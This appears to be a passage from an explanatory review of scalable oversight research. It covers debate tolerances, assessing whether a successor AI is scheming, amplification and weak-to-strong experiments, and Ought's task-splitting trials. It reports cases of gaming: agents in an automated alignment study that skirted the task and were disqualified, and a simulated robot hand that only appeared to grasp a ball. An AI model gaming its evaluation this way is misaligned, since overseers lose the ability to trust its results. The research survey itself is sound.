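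Suppose μ gives equal weight to 10,000 questions and ε is 1%, so the critic can replace up to 100 answers. An argument that rests on one answer about maintenance will lose, because the critic can replace that answer. An argument that has 201 correct answers and needs only a majority of them will survive, because at least 101 will remain. Irving says that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, the defender can win exactly when some argument is robust to errors on a fraction ε of the questions.

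ε is both an assumption about how often people are wrong and a limit on how much the critic may throw away. If ε is lower than H's real error rate, the critic can't remove all the mistakes that a false argument relies on, but if ε is much higher, the critic can defeat true arguments.

The result also depends on whether μ describes the questions people normally get or the ones that trained debaters end up asking them. Developers can observe the debaters' questions directly, but may not know the distribution of normal ones. Suppose μ describes normal questions, H answers 99% of them correctly, and the debaters learn to ask only a kind that makes up 0.5% of them. H could then be wrong on every question the debaters ask and still satisfy the assumption.

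The rejection rule is also far too large to write down, since it has to cover every possible question. Irving's solution adapts cross-examination. Once the critic has seen the main question, the developers save a copy of the critic, called Cliff, and query it about each answer separately, resetting it every time. They can test Cliff on questions from μ to check that it doesn't reject too many. But Cliff needs to have computed in advance which answers to reject, and this could be very hard.

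*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists good human input and the absence of obfuscated arguments as separate assumptions, and no single result covers both. Prover-estimator debate works with computationally limited debaters but assumes H's judgement is correct, while the rejection rule allows for H's mistakes but assumes computationally unlimited debaters. Irving expected that something useful would still hold with limited debaters, though he wasn't confident.

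### How to choose the tolerance

Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose a value for ε. Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments could verify, but for many important questions we have no correct answers to compare with H's.

UK AISI replied with two options. If the developers know μ, they can sometimes give a sample of its questions to teams of experts with more time and compare the answers. If H agreed with the experts on all of 300 randomly chosen questions, this would be good evidence (at the usual 95% level) that H disagrees with them on less than 1% of all the questions. This test wouldn't detect mistakes that H and the experts share. The other option is to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it a little. This finds the largest tolerance at which the system still makes useful progress, but that may be 2% when people are wrong 5% of the time.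 UK AISI admits that this isn't a great option.

The same discussion raised a more pessimistic case. The questions relevant to one problem are usually a tiny share of all questions. Everything H could say about one city's two transit designs might make up far less than 1% of μ, so a critic who chooses its rule after hearing the main question could reject all of it, and no argument about those designs would survive, however good the evidence. A narrower μ would prevent this, but people's error rate on those few questions might be much higher, and the developers would have to measure that rate again.

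### Ten papers and one assumption

In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, argued that some questions remain hard to judge after a person has split them up. They consider a plan in which AI agents do the research needed to show that the next, more capable agent is safe. The agents finish by producing an overall safety assessment, which gives the probability that the new agent isn't scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden aim.

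Some of the work, such as proving a theorem, has clear standards. Other tasks are fuzzy, meaning that experts may disagree about what a good result is. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues focus on fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge. For example, one sub-question of a safety assessment might be how much an experiment on a specially trained model reveals about the new agent. If H gives the experiment too much weight, the whole assessment can fail, even if everybody reports the result correctly.

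Existing oversight methods, including amplification and debate, assume that one person can answer each sub-question clearly and correctly. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting a question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it open how far this holds for safety research. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. For example, an agent might name the file for a scheming test "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such errors, but in safety research an overly optimistic assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous agent before anybody finds the mistake.

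Correct research can also lead to the wrong conclusion. In the main example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent writes ten papers that each give some evidence that the agent's successor isn't scheming. All ten rely on the same theory of how such agents behave. Bowkis and colleagues give no figures, so those that follow are only illustrative.

Suppose the developers start with a 50% probability that the new agent is scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if it isn't. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming double ten times, to 1,024 to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose that after reading the papers, the developers still see a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers reveal nothing and the probability goes back to 50%. The overall probability is then

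0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5.1%,

or about fifty times as high. Ten more papers based on the same theory would lower it only to 5.0%. If instead five of the original papers relied on one theory and five on another, each with an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the probability would be about 1.1%.

| Evidence (illustrative figures) | Probability of scheming |
|---|---|
| Ten independent papers | 0.1% |
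| Ten papers, one shared theory | 5.1% |
| Twenty papers, one shared theory | 5.0% |
| Ten papers, two separate theories | 1.1% |

None of the papers has to be wrong, so a critic looking for a false sub-answer may not find one. The critic could object to how the defender combines the papers, but H would then have to judge how all ten are related, which is the kind of broad judgement that splitting was supposed to avoid. The result also depends heavily on the 10% chance that the theory is wrong. If the real chance is 30%, the probability of scheming is 15%.

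According to Bowkis and colleagues, no existing protocol satisfactorily handles uncertain sub-answers that are correlated in this way. The dependence can be hard to see, since a group of papers may be related even when no two of them are. Prover-estimator debate partly addresses this, because the estimator gives probabilities for combinations of sub-claims as well as for each one. But its theorem assumes a fixed rule that turns the true sub-answers into the higher-level answer, and for the ten papers, working out that rule is the difficult part.

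A developer could reduce the problem by having an agent choose a few key papers, but would then have to trust the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent could instead write a few new papers that capture what the whole collection showed. A separate agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new papers alone, and its success would show how much of the collection's content the new papers had kept. To test such methods, Bowkis and colleagues propose using research problems that people have solved but the models have not seen, and tasks that experts can judge easily but other people can't. In both cases the researchers would know the right answer and could measure how often an overseer reaches it.

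## Training experiments with simulated overseers

Researchers can measure how often an overseer is right by choosing problems whose answers they already know. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2018, when they tested iterated amplification on five kinds of puzzle with a short program in place of the human.

### Five puzzles and an overseer that never errs

Each puzzle gives the agent a set of facts, such as a list of one-way links between points, and asks questions about them. The program splits every question by a fixed rule. It can also look up individual facts and always gets correct answers.

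| Task | What the agent has to work out | Queries to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an object ends up after k identical shuffles | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable that depends on earlier variables | 6,000 |
| Union find | The label that belongs to a point's group | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The number of links between two points | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern | 10,000 |

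Training began with puzzles of size 8, such as shuffles of 8 objects, and worked up to size 64. The size increased whenever X matched at least 85% of the amplified overseer's answers, so even this schedule didn't depend on knowing the correct answers.

Christiano and colleagues also trained the same kind of model directly on correct answers. X learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than this comparison model. They plotted accuracy during training but gave no final figures. Generating the targets roughly doubled the computation per question, because each target took between 3 and 10 calls to both X and H', the model that stands in for the overseer. But the comparison model needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed only thousands of examples of how to split a question. An expert supplying this data by hand would have about a thousand times less work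 with amplification. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need far more examples.

Copies of X help produce the targets X trains on, so training could have cycled without improving or drifted away from the right answers, but it did neither on these puzzles. To keep training stable, Christiano and colleagues generated the targets using X's recent parameters, averaged over about 1,000 training batches, instead of its latest parameters.

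### How accuracy slips from one depth to the next

In permutation powering, σ is a fixed shuffle and σᵏ(x) is the position that object x reaches after k shuffles. The program splits the question in half:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)) and σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x))).

To find where x goes after 13 shuffles, H takes three steps:

1. H asks a copy of X where x is after six shuffles. The copy answers y.
2. H asks a copy where an object that starts at y is after six shuffles. The copy answers z.
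3. H looks up where one more shuffle moves z, and gives that as the final answer.

H can work out three shuffles from lookups alone, and X learned its six-shuffle answers from pairs of three-shuffle answers. Questions about more shuffles build on shorter ones in the same way, so the questions fall into five depths: 2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63 shuffles.

At the first depth H needs no help, and the amplified overseer's accuracy soon reached 100%. At every other depth H needs two correct answers from the depth below. A shuffle never sends two objects to the same position, so a wrong answer in the first step makes the final answer wrong unless a second mistake cancels it. Distillation then lowers accuracy a little further, so X was always less accurate than the amplified overseer it imitated.

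Christiano and colleagues say the amplified overseer at each depth is only slightly less accurate than X at the depth below. The drop has to be slight because such losses compound. If each answer depended on two answers from the depth below, and X independently failed to learn 1% of the overseer's correct answers at each depth, X's accuracy would fall to 73% by the fifth depth.

### A check inside the overseer

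The program can also answer "?", which means the sub-answers are inconsistent or inconclusive. To find the distance from x to y in the shortest-path task, H first checks for a link from x to y. If there is one, the answer is 1. Otherwise, H asks X for the first stop on the way, z, and checks for a link from x to z. If there isn't one, X's answer is impossible and H returns "?". If there is, H asks X for the distance from z to y and adds 1.

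This catches some mistakes with one lookup, but it can't catch a first stop that exists and leads to a detour. H therefore uses a separate procedure to choose the first stop. It compares X's suggestion with a second candidate, which is sometimes a random neighbour of x, and keeps whichever is closer. The random picks let H find a better stop than X suggested, and X can then learn it. But the comparison relies on X's own distance estimates, so if X always underestimates the distance from a particular stop, H will keep choosing it.

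Christiano and colleagues left out "?" answers when they measured whether X had reached 85% accuracy, because X could predict "?" correctly without having mastered the task. An overseer can look very consistent if it often gives up and answers "?".

These experiments did not test a fallible overseer, because the program acting as overseer split every question, looked up every fact and combined the sub-answers without error. H' could mispredict the program, but it was learning a simple rule from thousands of examples. Christiano and colleagues also say that the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can split interesting real problems.

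### Putting mistakes into the overseer

Richard Möhn, an independent researcher, set out in 2019 to fill this gap. *Announcing the Farlamp project* describes his plan to take the 2018 system, make its overseer fail some of the time, and measure whether amplification and distillation raised or lowered the failure rate. Farlamp is short for "failures in RL-based amplification" (RL is reinforcement learning). Möhn wanted to find out whether iterated amplification needs explicit reliability amplification, such as voting, to work in practice. He planned to study agents trained on scores and agents trained by imitation.

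Möhn began with imitation, using a tiny model and easy tasks. Training took about 4,000 steps, or roughly 25 minutes on a computer without a graphics processor, whereas the original runs had taken at least 100,000 steps. He was encouraged that the agent learned to be more reliable than its overseer. In the 2018 experiments, X had always performed worse than the amplified overseer, but that overseer made no mistakes of its own that training could filter out.

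This is weak evidence. Möhn wrote that small experiments of this kind don't yield many insights. His other results either confirmed what he already understood about the code or were useless because of his mistakes. Christiano funded his work for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. Two funds then rejected his grant applications, as he recounts in *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), and the project ended before he reached the experiments with scores.

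Those experiments would have tested Christiano's expectation that training on scores tolerates random failures. They might also have shown how quickly an agent finds failures that aren't random. OpenAI had already seen one such case in 2017, when people rated a simulated robot hand on how well it grasped a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball.

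### Why scattered errors average out

Suppose the amplified overseer gives the right position in a 64-object shuffle 90% of the time, and otherwise picks one of the other 63 at random. Each wrong position then comes up about 0.16% of the time. An agent that learns these frequencies perfectly gives the right position a probability of 90%. It will be wrong as often as the overseer if it samples its answer from these probabilities, but it will always be right if it gives the most likely answer. The earlier calculations in which an agent inherits its overseer's failure rate assume that the agent samples.

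Neural networks can learn to classify images accurately even when most of their training labels are wrong. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, adding up to 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. At that level, about 11 labels in 101 are correct, where random labelling alone would give about 10. The best network recognised 91% of new digits. On a harder set of photographs in ten categories, a network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels for each correct one.

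Rolnick and colleagues suggest that this works because each training step averages the adjustments from a batch of examples. Random labels push the network in many directions and roughly cancel out, while correct labels push it in the same direction. Consistent with this explanation, larger batches made training more robust. The network also needs more correct labels as the noise increases. To reach 90% accuracy, it needed 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, and 10,000 when each came with fifty.

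Training can average over different questions of the same kind, whereas voting requires several copies to answer the same question. Rolnick and colleagues found essentially no difference between adding wrong labels to the same images and adding them to new ones. Sound answers about other forecasts can therefore outweigh an overseer's mistake on one, provided the agent treats the forecasts as similar.

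Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, give the limit for the simplest case, in which a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the wrong classes. With K classes and enough data, certain networks become as accurate as possible if the share of wrong labels is below

(K − 1)/K.

The limit is 90% for ten digits, 98.4% for the 64 positions of a shuffle, and only 50% for a yes-or-no question, which is also where majority voting stops helping.

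### Why consistent errors survive

Rolnick and colleagues also tested wrong labels that favour one class, for example by labelling many sevens as "one". With 20 noisy labels for each correct one, accuracy stayed close to its level under random noise as long as the correct label was at least slightly more common than any single wrong one, and broke down only when the most common wrong label became about as frequent.

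In these tests the wrong label could depend on the digit but not on the particular image. A person might instead misread every seven with a crossbar. Every crossed seven in the training data would then have the wrong label, and the network would learn to misread them, even if the overall error rate were 1%, far below any of the limits above.

In iterated amplification, such a mistake can also spread from smaller questions to larger ones. If the program for permutation powering always omits the extra shuffle that an odd number requires, it answers a question about three shuffles with the position after two. The answer for six combines two answers for three, so it becomes the position after four, and the answer for 13 becomes the position after eight. Of the 62 questions from 2 to 63 shuffles, X would reliably learn the right answer only for 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. It would learn its answers to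 the other questions just as confidently, and copies of X would agree on them.

In one online debate about the label-noise results, one side asked why biased human ratings should do more than slightly reduce performance, given that networks can still learn from data with twenty noisy labels for each correct one. The other side answered that human errors are regular and easy to describe, so the best prediction of what people will say includes their mistakes. The first side replied that this describes a perfect learner, and that the results of real training depend on details such as what the model learned beforehand and when training stops. Experiments with weak teachers provide evidence about that reply.

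### Strong students with weak teachers

A student that already knows something about the task may avoid learning some of its teacher's errors. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using small language models in place of fallible people. Their students had already learned a great deal from text, unlike the agents of 2018, which began by answering at random. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do with perfect supervision.

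Burns and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

The ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0.

Students beat their teachers in almost every case, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovered about half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers, but could recover more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, which is the task closest to what an agent learns from an overseer's scores.

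Burns and colleagues also tested a chain of models, in which each student labels data for a slightly larger one. This resembles iterated amplification without the amplification step, since no teacher gets help from copies. On chess, a chain with two intermediate models did better than training the last model directly on the first one's labels. The chain helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on chatbot preferences, so passing labels along a chain doesn't by itself make up for a weak first teacher.

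### How much students copy

The students did learn some of their teachers' mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that students often agreed with their teacher on a larger share of questions than the teacher got right. If a teacher is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student must be repeating the teacher's mistakes on at least 10% of all questions.

Copying also increased during training. When the student was much stronger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the peak would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points on chatbot preferences and 15 on language tasks. But Burns and colleagues could identify the peak only by checking against correct answers, which an overseer of work beyond human scale doesn't have.

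Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, which surprised Burns and colleagues because larger models have more capacity to imitate. The research group EleutherAI observes that a student, like the human simulator, could fit its labels better by copying the errors in them. Students often don't copy them, and Burns and colleagues attribute this to salience: a strong model already represents the task, so it learns the task more easily than a weak model's odd mistakes. In early experiments with artificial errors, students did better when the errors were harder to imitate.

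Burns and colleagues reduced copying further by changing the training objective to reward the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the label. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it made results slightly worse for smaller students. In iterated amplification, the change would also carry a different risk, because H's judgement defines a good answer. An agent that confidently overrules H may be correcting H's arithmetic or replacing H's view of what the city should value. Both lower the rate of agreement, so that rate can't show which has happened.

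Burns and colleagues warn that copying the supervisor may be easier to avoid in their setup than with human supervisors. Their strong models were unlikely to have learned how a smaller model goes wrong, but future models will probably represent human behaviour very well. The warning applies strongly to iterated amplification, where X was trained in every earlier round to answer as H would, so H's habits may be as salient to X as the task is.

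### When a student corrects its teacher

Researchers have since looked for theoretical conditions under which a student corrects its teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) relate the student's expected advantage to how far its predictions differ from the teacher's. They find improvement more likely when the student comes close to the teacher's posterior mean, roughly the teacher's prediction with random errors averaged out.

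Theoretical work also suggests that training for too long can hurt. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a simple image network that teaches a more complex one. With plenty of data, the student corrects wrong labels early on, but further training can undo part of the gain. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against excessive training. Its bounds on the student's error depend on the weak teacher's accuracy and calibration, meaning how closely the teacher's confidence matches how often it is right. A confidently wrong teacher therefore limits even a more capable student, and more training alone doesn't remove that limit.

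Most of these explanations give the student an advantage over its teacher, such as a larger network or training that stops early, but in iterated amplification successive agents may be the same size. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) shows that a student without such an advantage can still outperform its teacher. Both fit a linear relationship using the same method, and the student trains until it fits its labels exactly. The teacher labels only a limited number of examples, so the student can't fully reproduce the teacher, and what it fails to reproduce can include the teacher's errors.

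That advantage depends on having few labels, because a trained teacher gives the same wrong answer whenever it sees the same input, and more examples help the student copy it. As Burns and colleagues note, fitting a teacher's labels with unlimited data should produce a perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. More data protected against label noise in Rolnick and colleagues' experiments because they drew the wrong labels at random, so more examples made the right answer stand out. H' and X can generate many targets with little effort. Each extra target helps the next agent average out the overseer's random slips, but also helps it learn the overseer's consistent mistakes.

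The most favourable result comes from *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026), which studies a simplified two-layer network whose strength depends on its width. For one type of target, the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's, much as the failure rate does under an ideal three-way vote. With other targets or stopping times, the improvement is smaller or disappears. An overseer would have to know which case applies before relying on distillation to reduce the errors in its answers.

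The mix of training questions affects systematic mistakes. A spurious correlation is a pattern that holds in most training examples but isn't what makes an answer right. For example, narrow margins of error might accompany careful forecasts in most cases and careless ones in a minority. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses students whose teachers learned from such data. On the part of the error that comes from the correlation, the student is guaranteed to do at least as well as its teacher when minority cases make up the same share of the teacher's training data and of the questions it labels. In iterated amplification, H's sub-questions determine which cases come up, so that share could change from round to round.

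### Searching for better training methods

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an attempt to have AI agents improve weak-to-strong training. The teacher and student were open models with about half a billion and four billion parameters, respectively. Two researchers spent seven days refining four methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a set of chat tasks. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, sharing their findings and receiving a PGR score for each idea. They reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

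So a student model does not inevitably copy a weak teacher's errors, at least for this pair of models. It is less clear how well the methods carry over to other tasks and models. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which the agents had worked on. The second best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement, though it had tested only one idea with a simple way of scoring.

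The search also relied on correct answers, which iterated amplification lacks. Every PGR score requires them, so the agents could keep whatever worked without understanding why. Even so, some agents found ways around the task. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the student to choose it without consulting the teacher. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge to see whether it passed. Anthropic's researchers detected and disqualified both entries.

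## Experiments in which people split up a task

In all these experiments a program or a small model stood in for the person, so they didn't test whether people can split a real question into parts, give the parts to helpers who don't know what the whole is for, and combine the answers without losing something important. Ought, a small research organisation, began testing this in 2018. It used the term "factored cognition" to mean solving a hard problem through sub-questions that someone can answer without knowing the rest of the problem. No model took part, so people played both H and the copies.

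### Reading questions in ninety seconds

In late 2018, Ought (2018) held seven one-hour online sessions, each with 7 to 10 people from AI research organisations. In six of them, participants worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Software called Mosaic showed each participant one small piece of the problem at a time, usually for 90 seconds. The participant could answer it or write sub-questions for others.

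A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took a group at least one to two hours, so the groups finished only a few of the problems they tried. Ought blamed part of this on the time limit, which made people frantic. It came to prefer limiting how much each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters. The participants also had no settled habits for decisions such as whether to hand back time they couldn't use well.

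To save time, Ought added "oracles", participants with full background information who answer the less interesting sub-questions directly. This makes larger problems feasible, but an oracle's answers are more reliable than those of someone who sees only part of the problem, so the experiment no longer measures the errors such a person would have made on those sub-questions.

Ought was confident that its participants could learn to solve these questions reliably with more practice and time. It also suspected that the sessions hadn't yet reached the hard part of the problem. The group took at least twelve times as long as one person, but distillation is supposed to turn a slow group into a fast agent, so the slowness is not a serious objection in itself. How often the group gets the right answer when given enough time matters more, and seven short sessions couldn't show that.

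### Forty problems and one wrong line

*Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes a relay that Ought also ran, between September and November 2018. In it, 103 volunteer programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that need both mathematics and code. Each player had ten minutes with a shared set of notes and a program, then handed both to someone who hadn't seen the earlier work. Nobody told the players how to split the problem.

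The volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. This is a poor result, but they worked for only 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, and one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Only 25 of the problems passed through more than five people. Ought noted that some of the volunteers couldn't have solved these problems alone either. The scoring was also strict, and counted one problem as unsolved although its answer was off by only 0.00000001. Goldhaber and Evans did not carefully compare the relay with people working alone, and concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient.

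The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on one problem. They made substantial progress, but one line of the program set the entry for a number's first digit to the wrong value. The mistake carried over into everything later players built on that line, and it was still there when the last player finished. Finding it required understanding both the problem and the program, and ten minutes was too short for that. The players at least knew something was wrong, because Project Euler checks answers, but an amplified overseer would have no such warning when working on a question with no known answer.

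One player described opening ten-page documents that took the whole turn to read. The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Preparing such a job takes up part of someone's turn, and Ought found that people needed several attempts before they stopped trying to solve the problem themselves and began preparing work for the next player. Some players wrote tests for parts of the program, a kind of check that might have caught the wrong line.

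Much of the relay players' work was finding a strategy and explaining it to strangers, which the agents in the million-step puzzle didn't have to do.

### From producing answers to judging them

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) reports that its experiments changed in March 2019. Before then, participants split up a task, such as listing all the nouns in a sentence, which Ought calls factored generation. After that, somebody else supplied the answer and participants split up the work of judging it, which Ought calls factored evaluation.

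The change got around two difficulties of the earlier experiments. When experts supply the answers, participants no longer need the skill to produce them, so researchers can learn more from a failure about how well splitting up the task works. Judging can also take much less work, because a group needs to look only at the disputed parts of an answer. And an overseer who can judge answers can supply the scores for training an agent, even if nobody can demonstrate the task.

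By October 2019 more than 60 participants were spending over 150 hours a week between them on a version that combined splitting up the task with debate. A judge who could read at most 650 characters had to answer a question about a long music review. Two experts had read the whole review, and one of them was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six further questions, and each went to a new judge, who chose between the experts' answers by the same procedure. The experts could lie about anything except the review's exact wording.

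### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought (2020) reports detailed results for a simpler version, in which an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from sub-claims, each supported by short quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against it. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. For the top step, the judge had to assume that all the sub-claims were true and say whether the main claim followed.

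At least four people judged each step, and an argument passed only if all its steps passed. Ought compared this with judges who saw only the claim, and with judges who saw the claim and a few quotations but no sub-claims.

| What the judges had | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
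| An argument split into steps | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the cut-offs for each row after looking at the data. It picked the ones that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of accepted claims correct. For the split arguments, that meant rejecting a step if roughly its most sceptical judge gave it less than a 23% chance of holding. When Ought instead used the median judgement and required 75%, accuracy fell to 55%. Ought says that the results don't show a difference between the second and third rows, so the evidence that quotations help is stronger than the evidence that splitting helps.

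Even with the best cut-offs, the judges rejected more than half of the true claims. Requiring every step to pass makes such rejections likely. If each sound step has an independent 85% chance of being accepted, an argument with four sound steps passes only 52% of the time. Arguments in the trial had 4.2 steps on average.

Ought had expected to smooth out occasional errors by combining several judgements, but people disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe claims, and the average estimate for most steps was above 50% even when the claim was false. Adding more judges would average out the disagreement but would not correct this bias.

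### How a misjudged step became a wrong verdict

One false claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world although China had banned the film. The argument for it had four sub-claims:

1. The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history.
2. The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism.
3. The reviewer describes the political reaction to it.
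4. The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

The judges of the top step had to assume that all four sub-claims were true and decide whether the main claim followed. It seemed to follow, so they accepted it. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and none of the sub-claims covered whether the political statement was what pleased him. The other steps also passed, so the procedure returned "true" for a false claim. The second expert could reply only with quotations and couldn't point out the gap, because no quotation states that evidence is missing.

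Here the mistake was in combining the sub-answers, so checking only the sub-claims would have missed it. Ought examined the errors under a looser cut-off, which let through nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones. In eight of the nine, the judges had overlooked missing evidence, and in eight the individual steps were too complex.

Other steps went wrong because the judge had too little to read. In one, the claim that a film was about high-school activists rested on two quotations from a review, which called the characters rich kids and brats. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. This was clear from remarks throughout the review, such as a mention that one of them had graduated from college, but not from any short quotation. A judge who saw only the two quotations could reasonably find the claim likely, even though it would seem very unlikely to someone who had read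 the review.

Such an error comes from how someone split up the review, and even a capable judge can make it. Every judge who receives the same piece is likely to make it, so a vote among them won't help. A judge who can ask for more context might avoid the error, but only if they notice that something is missing.

Most rejections of true claims had a related cause. In eight of the twelve, the expert who built the argument had made mistakes, such as choosing too vague a claim. In six, the evidence was indirect or ambiguous. For example, a reviewer may spend a whole paragraph making a film sound good without saying that it is.

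Ought thought that larger trees, and rebuttals that can make their own claims, would help with many of these errors, but it tested neither. It also warned that its own staff had written the claims used in the experiments and had been told to choose ones that suited a two-level argument. Ought stopped its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and went on to build Elicit, a tool that at first helped forecasters reason. Before that, it had begun to automate the splitting of tasks. An early system based on the language model GPT-2 answered about 30% of factual questions correctly by breaking them into sub-questions, searching the web for each and combining the results.

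### Summarising a book from summaries of its parts

Ought's participants produced no training data that anyone used to train the next agent. OpenAI came closer to iterated amplification in Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. Their model, a version of GPT-3, could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, far less than a novel. It summarised a book as follows:

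1. A fixed program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens. An average book has about 200 of them.
2. The model summarises each passage. It also sees summaries of earlier passages, as many as will fit.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the same model summarises the result.
4. This repeats until one summary is left, usually after three rounds of summarising summaries.

For these small tasks, people wrote example summaries for the model to imitate and then compared pairs of its summaries, and the developers trained it to produce the kind people preferred. People who judged a summary near the top of the tree read the summaries below it instead of the book. Each judgement would have cost more than 50 times as much if they had had to read the whole book.

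The experiment by Wu and colleagues leaves out two parts of iterated amplification. A program split the task, so nobody had to think of a good sub-question, and nobody could ask one when a summary seemed odd. Wu and colleagues also didn't distil the process into a single model that summarises a book in one step.

The final test used the 40 most popular books of 2020, which the model hadn't seen. Two people read each book in full, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. They agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of the model's summaries were better. The best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for more than 15%. Some human summaries scored no higher than that, but on average the model's were much worse.

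The whole-book summaries also scored clearly lower than the model's work on any of the smaller tasks. Wu and colleagues explain that errors at lower levels compound each time the model combines summaries. An overseer who had checked only the separate steps would therefore have overrated the final summary.

A misreading of *Pride and Prejudice* shows how an error can start and why the training did little to stop it. In one passage, a man asks a character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he is inviting her to dance, but the model was given only the passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. At the next level, the model's input therefore includes a marriage proposal. Raters were told to judge a summary only against the text the model had received, so a summary that repeats the proposal counts as accurate. A summary that omits it may even score lower,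 because a proposal is an important event. A person who knew the novel would notice the mistake at once, but the method is meant for cases where nobody has read the whole text.

Information can be lost without any single step being wrong. Signs of growing love or resentment may run through a whole novel, each too minor for a chapter summary, so the theme never reaches the final summary. A clue in a mystery may be left out because it looks unimportant until the last chapter. A detail can also survive every round of summarising while its context disappears. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir, from a model trained only by imitation, introduces a woman called Laura who has breast cancer, without explaining who she is.

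Wu and colleagues indirectly tested how much information the last round of summarizing lost. They had another model use the summaries to answer questions about the stories. It scored higher with the several summaries from the level below than with the final one, about 21 against 18 on a measure of how closely its wording matched the correct answers. Some loss is unavoidable in a shorter text, but H faces the same loss whenever H works from a brief sub-answer.

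Training at the higher levels was difficult. A model trained on only the first dozen or so passages and their joint summary did about as well as one trained on the whole tree, and the last model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. One possible reason is that each improvement at the bottom changes the inputs to the higher levels, so the inputs there always differ from those the model was trained on. However, more training on passages generally led to better-rated summaries one level up. Amplification depends on this effect, although Wu and colleagues did not measure it systematically.

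Language models can now read an entire novel at once, so a developer would no longer have to split it up to fit the model's input limit. The overseer's difficulty has changed less, because a person who hasn't read the book still depends on summaries to judge the result.

### Whether problems split well enough

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that people can't split most problems well enough for iterated amplification to work. He accepts that production lines and competitive markets divide up work successfully, and he is more hopeful about mathematics than about problems that involve the real world. But an overseer who relies on splitting also has to split the sub-questions, and then their sub-questions, and a single question that nobody can split may spoil the whole answer. If 2% of questions can't be split, 55% of trees with 40 questions contain at least one such question.

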